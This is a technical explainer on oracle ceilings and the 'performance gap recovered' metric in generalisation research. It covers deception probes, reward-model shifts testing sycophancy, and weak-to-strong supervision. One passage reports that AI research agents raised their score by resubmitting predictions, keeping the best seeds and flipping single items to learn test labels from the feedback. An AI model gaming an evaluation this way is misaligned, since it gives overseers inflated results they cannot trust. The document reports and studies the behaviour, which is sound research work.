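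The ceiling can depend strongly on how much target data the oracle is trained on. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports this for Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. An ERM network trained on three styles scored 62.9% on the fourth, artistic images. Refitting its last layer on 20% of the artistic images raised this to 68.0%, and refitting it on 80% raised it to 74.7%. The apparent oracle gap for this network is therefore 5.1 points with the smaller sample and 11.8 with the larger. The smaller sample has at most about a dozen images for each of the 65 classes.

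A learning curve can reveal this problem. The experimenter trains the oracle on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the available target data. If the score is still rising when all the data is used, the ceiling is probably higher than the last score. A pooled oracle is a useful second check because it trains on more data, but it doesn't always score higher. In the X-ray results, OracleMerged scored slightly higher than OracleID on eight findings but lower on pneumonia.

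Poor tuning can also lower the ceiling. In WILDS, the in-distribution baselines used hyperparameters chosen for performance under shift, and Koh and colleagues note that this makes the measured gaps slightly too small. Tuning the oracle's hyperparameters separately avoids this problem.

The oracle's score also varies across seeds. On the wheat data, the gap is 13.7 points, with a standard error of 1.5 calculated from the reported standard deviations. Papers that report one oracle run but several runs of each method leave out the oracle's contribution to this error.

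### When the oracle scores too high

An oracle can also exploit a relationship that exists only in the target, which no source-trained method could learn. Zhang and colleagues created such a case by adding a column to the eICU data that recorded, with errors, whether each patient died. The column was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three source regions and for 90% in the South, the target region.

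| Model | AUROC in the South |
|---|---|
| OracleID, with the column | 0.963 |
| ERM, without the column | 0.879 |
| OracleMerged, with the column | 0.767 |
| ERM, with the column | 0.305 |

ERM learned to rely on the column and did worse than chance. OracleID learned to reverse it, which works only in the South. A method without target data could at best ignore the column, so 0.879 is a fairer ceiling. By that measure, OracleID sets the ceiling 0.084 too high, and OracleMerged sets it 0.112 too low because its training data contained both patterns.

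Real shortcuts are harder to spot. In RxRx1, each well of treated cells appears in two images. Koh and colleagues trained the pooled oracle on one image from each target well and tested it on the other. Peculiarities of individual wells may have raised its score, but they would not help on a new experiment. The deception probes could have a similar problem, since a high AUROC shows only that a probe can separate the two groups of answers in that dataset, and those groups may differ in wording or topic as well as in honesty.

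There are three ways to check for this:

- Split the target by patient, well or recording session instead of by single item, and see whether the oracle's score falls.
- Remove or scramble a suspected shortcut and train the oracle again.
- Test the oracle on a second target. A collapse there suggests that it relied on something local, although an ordinary shift between the two targets could also lower its score.

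### Choosing hyperparameters on the target

Oracle selection gives a method far less information about the target than training on it does, because it uses target accuracy only to choose among already trained candidates. Choosing one of 20 candidates gives at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits about the target.

DomainBed's first release compared oracle selection with two rules that use no target data. The first is the usual choice by accuracy on held-out source data. The second, leave-one-domain-out, trains a model on all source domains but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each domain. It chooses the hyperparameters with the best average and then trains on all source domains. ERM scored as follows under each rule:

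| Selection rule | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | TerraIncognita | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source data | 67.0 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 46.2 | 73.2 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 74.3 |

Most of the differences come from two datasets, TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST. Colored MNIST is a set of digits whose colour helps to predict the label in a way that changes between domains. On the other five datasets, the rule hardly matters.

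Oracle selection also changed the ranking of the methods. IRM, for example, rose from eighth of nine on average accuracy to second, because its score on Colored MNIST went from 51.8 to 70.2. Without that dataset, IRM would have come last under oracle selection.

Without a limit on queries to the target data, a researcher could try so many candidates that selection would amount to training on the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore allowed 20 queries per method, one for each hyperparameter setting, and always used the final checkpoint. They note that the result can be too optimistic, because it uses the target, or too pessimistic, because the limit restricts the search. On Office-Home, ERM scored 67.1 with oracle selection and 67.5 with selection on source data, so oracle selection is not a ceiling even for the method it tunes.

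Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* how far selection can fall short of training. They trained deception probes on simple factual statements, using pairs of instructions that told a language model to be honest or deceptive, and tested the probes on ten deception datasets.

| Use of target labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None: a standard pair of instructions | 0.689 on average |
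| One probe for all datasets, chosen with 150 labelled examples from three of them | 0.721 on average |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen by its score there | 0.797 on average |
| A probe trained on 80% of each dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The third figure is somewhat inflated, because the same examples were used to select the winner and to score it. It is still far below the fourth. A reader who took 0.797 as the ceiling would think the standard probe was within 0.11 of the best possible result. The fourth figure could also be too high, since near-perfect separation may depend on features specific to each dataset.

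Researchers can also use target data to choose hyperparameters without reporting it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measured how much accuracy this hidden oracle selection could add. On three domains of NICO++, a dataset of objects against different backgrounds, choosing the best hyperparameters separately for each target raised average accuracy by 1.26 points over selection on source data. Using one setting for all three targets reduced the gain to 0.72 points. On three domains of another dataset, DomainNet, the same change reduced the gain from 0.82 to 0.53 points. The paper therefore recommends testing every model on several targets. Some reduction is to be expected, because a single setting can never beat the best setting for each target.

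Pretraining may also leak information about the target. Most methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and some targets consist of similar photographs. On Office-Home, training only the last layer of such a network on the source gave 67.9%, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. With a network pretrained on unlabelled images, training the whole network did better, at 57.3% compared with 43.4% for the last layer alone. The paper takes this as evidence that the labelled photographs had already provided information about the target. Training the whole network may also have damaged good general features, which would lower its score even without a leak, and the paper cites a theory along these lines.

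The paper repeated a comparison of ten methods, this time with unlabelled pretraining and, where the dataset allowed it, two targets at a time. One method rose from seventh to second and another fell from third to eighth. The method that fell finished only 0.3 points behind ERM, so chance could explain part of its fall.

Oracle selection is easier to defend when it benefits only the competing methods. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a study of detectors for unfamiliar images, gives four baselines the constants that score best on the test sets. If a baseline still loses, a poorly chosen constant cannot be the reason, at least within the range of values tried.

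### Giving every model target data

Language models differ in how much of their training data resembles a given benchmark, so a higher score may reflect better preparation instead of a better model. To address this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on the same training set for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, in effect building a trained oracle from every model.

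They measured how well the rankings on two benchmarks agree by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Average agreement across all 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without the fine-tuning and 0.76 with it, and agreement rose for 274 of them. If there are no ties, an average pair of benchmarks ordered 76% of model pairs the same way without the fine-tuning and 88% with it. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

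Fine-tuning seems to have revealed an existing order among the models rather than creating this agreement artificially, for example by making all models alike. Among models without instruction tuning, rankings by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning already matched the later benchmark rankings well, with an average τ of 0.78.

Two features of the study probably make the agreement look stronger than it would be among models of similar ability. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models usually beat much smaller ones on any benchmark. The study also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. All the models date from before 2025.

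The train-before-test ranking is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to a task with labelled data. It cannot replace a ranking of generalisation methods, because it measures accuracy after training on the target (O) instead of accuracy without target data (T). Suppose two methods both reach 78% after training on the target, but one scores 70% without target data and the other 60%. Train-before-test would rank them equally, although the first handles the shift much better.

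## The share of the gap to the oracle that a method closes

A gain of two points over the baseline is small if the oracle is 30 points ahead and substantial if it is only five ahead. Researchers therefore often divide a method's result by a quantity that involves the oracle. Let S now be the method's score on the target instead of its source accuracy, Z the target score of a baseline such as ERM, and T the trained oracle's score, written O above. Papers use three ratios:

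- S/T compares the method's score with the oracle's.
- (S − Z)/T measures the gain over the baseline as a fraction of the oracle's score.
- (S − Z)/(T − Z) is the share of the gap closed. It is 0 for a method that matches the baseline and 1 for one that matches the oracle.

On one target, with the same Z and T for every method, all three ratios rise with S and give the same ranking. They can disagree once the ranking covers several targets. Suppose methods P and Q score as follows, in per cent:

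| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Z) | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Oracle (T) | 80 | 86 | 83 |
| Method P | 62 | 81 | 71.5 |
| Method Q | 56 | 85 | 70.5 |

The ratios, also in per cent, are:

| Ratio | P on targets 1 and 2 | P's average | Q on targets 1 and 2 | Q's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/T | 77.5, 94.2 | 85.8 | 70.0, 98.8 | 84.4 |
| (S − Z)/T | 15.0, 1.2 | 8.1 | 7.5, 5.8 | 6.7 |
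| (S − Z)/(T − Z) | 40.0, 16.7 | 28.3 | 20.0, 83.3 | 51.7 |

P leads on the first two ratios and Q on the third. The first two always rank methods in the same order, because the average of (S − Z)/T is the average of S/T minus the average of Z/T, and the average of Z/T is the same for every method. The share of the gap closed divides each gain by the room for improvement on that target, so Q's five points on target 2 count for more than twice as much as P's 12 points on target 1.

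S/T can be high even when a method does not improve on the baseline, which itself gets 93% on target 2. Replacing accuracies with error rates also changes S/T and (S − Z)/T, but not the share of the gap closed.

### Reward models in GENIES

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used the first two ratios to study reward models, which judge a language model's answers during its training. Their reward models compared two responses and picked the one that followed the instruction better. People can check such judgements only on tasks they understand, so the researchers wanted to know how well a reward model trained on those tasks would do on others.

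"Generalization Analogies" introduces 69 distribution shifts. Some are large, such as from Python problems in training to American history in testing. Others test for a particular mistake. In one of these, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in testing.

The baseline is the untuned language model LLaMA-30B, which picks the response with the higher average word probability. For the oracle, Clymer and colleagues tuned the model on at most 650 target examples, tried seven methods and kept the best for each target. On 81% of the targets, the best was LoRA, an ordinary form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

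After LoRA tuning on Python problems, the model reached an S/T of 87% on American history. But the untuned model already did well on many of the large shifts, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the tuned model's across all 69 shifts. Clymer and colleagues therefore ranked methods by (S − Z)/T, where Z is the untuned model's accuracy, so that methods get credit only for improving on it.

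The benchmark consists of 15 varied shifts selected from those on which LoRA generalised badly. A method that matched the oracle on all of them would have gained 48% on average. The best method, mass mean shift, gained 12%. It averages the model's internal activations for good and for bad responses and judges new responses by the direction between the two averages. LoRA gained 4%, and random guessing scored −1%. Dividing these gains by 48% shows that mass mean shift closed about 25% of the gap to the oracle and LoRA about 8%.

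No method won on every shift. LoRA beat mass mean shift on eight of the 15, and nearly two-thirds of mass mean shift's total lead came from the shift from short to long responses, where it gained 63% and LoRA gained nothing. Random guessing gained 52% there, because the untuned model was wrong far more often than right, so most of mass mean shift's 63% came from reaching chance accuracy. The results for single shifts average about 15% for mass mean shift and 8% for LoRA, somewhat above the headline figures, so the headline figures are best read as approximate.

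Clymer and colleagues found two flaws in their ceiling. First, tuning on the target can teach a model a new skill instead of bringing out one it already had. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, reached 99% on hard logic puzzles after such tuning, which they found suspicious. The limit of 650 examples is meant to reduce this problem. Second, a tuned model can exploit cues in the target set. In their tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), certain prompts always revealed the correct answer. For such targets, they trained and tested the oracle on a cleaned reference set without those prompts. But S and T then come from different items, so luck with the items no longer cancels between them.

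They also give S, Z and T for eight shifts from ordinary training topics to probing tests, all with LoRA. The ratios below are calculated from those scores, and all figures are percentages.

| Training data and test | Z | S | T | S/T | (S − Z)/T | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, reward seeking | 48.3 | 45.6 | 91.9 | 50 | −3 | −6 |
| Maths, personality traits | 87.2 | 65.0 | 100 | 65 | −22 | −173 |
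| History, punishment avoidance | 53.2 | 52.5 | 99.6 | 53 | −1 | −1 |
| History, unhelpful answers | 13.8 | 12.4 | 100 | 12 | −1 | −2 |
| Code, common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 | 63 | 19 | 34 |
| Code, requests for wrong answers | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 | 45 | 25 | 31 |
| Visual puzzles, trick questions | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100 | 13 | −24 | −37 |
| Visual puzzles, sycophancy | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 98 | 44 | 95 |

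The personality test has the second-highest S/T and by far the lowest share. Tuning lowered the score there by 22 points, and the untuned model was only 13 points below the oracle. The two tests that follow training on code swap ranks between the last two columns.

### The error of a share

Write r for the share (S − Z)/(T − Z). If S rises by one point, r rises by 1/(T − Z). If T rises by one point, r falls by about r/(T − Z), and if Z rises by one point, r falls by about (1 − r)/(T − Z). When the three scores have independent standard errors σ_S, σ_Z and σ_T, the standard error of the share is therefore approximately

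√( σ_S² + (1 − r)²·σ_Z² + r²·σ_T² ) / (T − Z)

Suppose all three standard errors are 2 points and the share is 20%. The square root is 2 × √(1 + 0.64 + 0.04) = 2.6 points. If the full gap is 30 points, the share is uncertain by 2.6/30, or 9 percentage points. If the gap is 6 points, the uncertainty is 43 percentage points.

The approximation understates the uncertainty for the smaller gap, which has a standard error of 2.8 points and could be close to zero. A safer choice is Fieller's interval, which contains every r for which S − (1 − r)·Z − r·T differs from zero by at most 1.96 times its own standard error. This interval runs from 2% to 36% for the 30-point gap and from −437% to 127% for the 6-point gap, so a measured share of 20% is almost uninformative when the gap is that small.

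If all three models answer the same n items, their errors partly cancel. The calculation can account for this by using the value sᵢ − (1 − r)·zᵢ − r·tᵢ for each item i, where sᵢ, zᵢ and tᵢ are the three models' results on that item. The standard error of r due to the choice of items is the standard deviation of these values, divided by √n and then by the gap. Variation between training seeds adds to this error.

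The baseline often contributes more to the uncertainty in this share than the method does. On the pneumonia X-rays described earlier, ERM scored 0.718, the best specialised method 0.756 and the oracle trained only on target data 0.841. The method therefore closes 31% of the gap, with a standard error of 14 percentage points if the runs are independent. More than nine-tenths of the variance in that estimate comes from ERM, whose scores varied most between repetitions, so extra runs of the new method would hardly reduce the standard error.

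Papers that print an error for a share may leave out the uncertainty in the baseline and the oracle. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 becomes a share of 0.421 ± 0.042. The error of 0.042 matches 0.009 divided by a gap of about 0.21, a calculation that treats the baseline and the oracle as exact. If each of them were also uncertain by 0.009, the error in the share would be about 0.052.

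### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

With several targets, a researcher can average the shares or divide the average gain by the average gap. In the example with P and Q, the average gains are 6.5 and 5.5 points and the average gap is 18 points, so dividing the averages gives 36% for P and 31% for Q. Averaging the shares gave 28% for P and 52% for Q, which reverses their ranking.

The two calculations differ only in their weights. For targets k = 1 to K with shares rₖ,

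Σ(Sₖ − Zₖ) / Σ(Tₖ − Zₖ) = Σ wₖ·rₖ, where wₖ = (Tₖ − Zₖ) / Σ(Tₖ − Zₖ)

The ratio of averages thus weights each share by the size of its gap, while the plain average weights all shares equally, even though those with the smallest gaps are the least certain. If every score again has a standard error of 2 points, Q's average share of 52% has a standard error of 22 points, and its ratio of averages, 31%, has a standard error of 10 points.

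For the eight GENIES shifts, the average share is −7% and the ratio of averages is 8%, so LoRA looks harmful by the first calculation and slightly helpful by the second. Leaving out the personality test raises the average share from −7% to 16%, but the ratio of averages only from 8% to 14%.

Equal weights can still make sense if every target matters equally and all the gaps are large. A median also limits the influence of a few extreme shares. Setting negative shares to zero is not a good way to do this because it removes only the bad results, which would raise the average for the eight shifts to 20%.

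### Performance gap recovered

The share of the gap closed is best known in AI safety under another name, performance gap recovered or PGR. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it to study whether a model can learn from a supervisor less capable than itself, as future models may have to learn from people. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its score is Z.
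2. Train a large model on the small model's predictions, including its mistakes. The score is S.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. The score is T.

Here the training labels differ from the test labels because they contain the small model's errors. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap closed was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when they added a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. When the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, the share was usually only about 10%.

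In one of their experiments, a method raised the ceiling as well as the student's score. They first trained the student on chatbot conversations without any ratings, which improved what it then learned from the weak labels. This extra training also improved a model trained on correct labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. The share of the gap closed still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, some of the general improvement would have counted as better generalisation.

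Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. The large student models had probably seen similar tasks during pretraining, and future models may imitate human errors more readily than these students imitated a small model's errors.

Later papers found problems with the measure. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR but adds that its variation across weak models gives no meaningful insight. One likely reason is that Z changes with the supervisor. Suppose the ceiling is 80. A student that scores 70 after learning from a supervisor that scores 60 has closed 50% of the gap. A student that scores 66 after learning from a supervisor that scores 40 has closed 65%, although it is the worse model.

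A positive share shows only that the student beat its supervisor. If a few correct labels are available, training the large model on those might work better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, the error of a large model trained on the few correct labels divided by the error of the weakly supervised one. A ratio below 1 means that training on the few correct labels gave a lower error than weak supervision.

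*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the original definition of the measure, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) applies it to the theory of linear regression. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calculates it from AUROC instead of accuracy, which can give a different share for the same three models.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) on a set of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

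The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues note that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many seeds and kept the best one. Others changed their prediction for a single item and learned the correct label from whether PGR went up. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, as the best score in any large comparison tends to be.

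Tests on other data give a better idea of how well the methods generalise. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Another of the top methods gained 0.5 points on a production model, a difference within the noise.

### Shares below 0 and above 1

When the oracle is clearly better than the baseline, a negative share means the method did worse than the baseline, and a share above 1 means it beat the oracle. Beating the oracle can happen by chance or because the oracle is weak.

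The share depends on the quality of the oracle's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on labels the models had generated themselves. On two tasks, judging truthfulness and checking mathematical solutions, this matched training on correct labels, so the share was about 1. On a third, judging which response was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from single human annotators. An oracle trained on those labels would have given a share above 1, because single annotators are less reliable than the majority vote of four people used in the test.

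The ceiling may also come from a different training procedure. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses a model trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling and calls the share "reasoning gap recovered". A value above 1 then means that learning from a weak model's worked solutions beat reinforcement learning, which can happen even if the ceiling model was trained and evaluated correctly.

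If the baseline beats the oracle, the denominator is negative and the share loses its meaning. In the intensive-care data described earlier, ERM scored 0.879, the pooled oracle 0.878 and the best specialised method 0.876. The formula gives that method a share of 300%, although it scored below both ERM and the oracle. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

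The baseline can also be so poor that the share is misleading, as with the short and long responses in GENIES. Reporting the score of random guessing helps to detect this. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents that play randomly generated game levels, recommends reporting the score of random play on both training and held-out levels. One agent scored 5.1 times as much as random play on held-out levels, but less than random play when it always took its most probable action.

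### A ceiling that needs no training

In an artificial task, researchers sometimes know exactly how the data are generated and can calculate the best possible score instead of training an oracle to estimate it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) does this for probes.

Garg trained small transformers to combine several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, but the true effects also vary between studies by a hidden amount. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer this hidden variance. A probe then tried to read the total precision of the studies from the network's activations:

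log Σ 1/(sampling variance + hidden variance)

The score is R², the proportion of the variance in this quantity that the predictions explain. The floor, which plays the part of Z, is the best R² possible from the sampling variances alone. The ceiling is the best R² possible from everything the network receives. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. For one set of studies, use Bayes' rule to find how probable each value of the hidden variance is, given the reported results.
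2. Average the quantity above over those probabilities. No other prediction from the same information has a smaller expected squared error.
3. Do this for many new sets of studies and calculate R².

Under the shift, sampling noise became the main source of variation between studies.

| | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
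| Share of the gap closed | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the share of the gap to the oracle that it closed did not fall. Garg concludes that the data had become less informative and that the network's representation had not deteriorated. This conclusion applies only to what a probe can read from the activations. The network's own predictions got worse, going from within 3% of a reference error to between 2.1 and 2.6 times that error. The reference uses the true hidden variance, which the network never sees, so some of the increase may have been unavoidable.

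Scarce target data, poor tuning or an unlucky seed cannot make an exact ceiling too low. But a method without target data may still be unable to reach it, because the calculation in step 1 uses the shifted distribution.

For photographs, patient records or ordinary text, nobody knows the exact probability of each label given the input, so the ceiling can't be calculated exactly. Garg estimated it from samples for real data on gene activity in single cells, and warns that an estimate below the true ceiling inflates the share. For most of the published language-model probes in the study, Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only make the share too low.

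One of those probes shows how much the floor matters too. It predicts the state of an Othello board from a network given only the moves, and its accuracy is 0.74. The ceiling here is 1, since the moves determine the board. With chance accuracy (0.46) as the floor, the probe closes 52% of the gap. But a predictor that uses who placed each disc and ignores all captures gets 0.80, and with that as the floor, the share is −30%.

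When only a trained oracle is available, its score and a perfect score can bracket the share. On target 1 of the first example, method P scores 62 and the baseline scores 50. P closes 40% of the gap to the trained oracle's 80 and 24% of the gap to a perfect score of 100. If the best possible score lies between 80 and 100, P's true share lies between 24% and 40%, ignoring errors in the scores.
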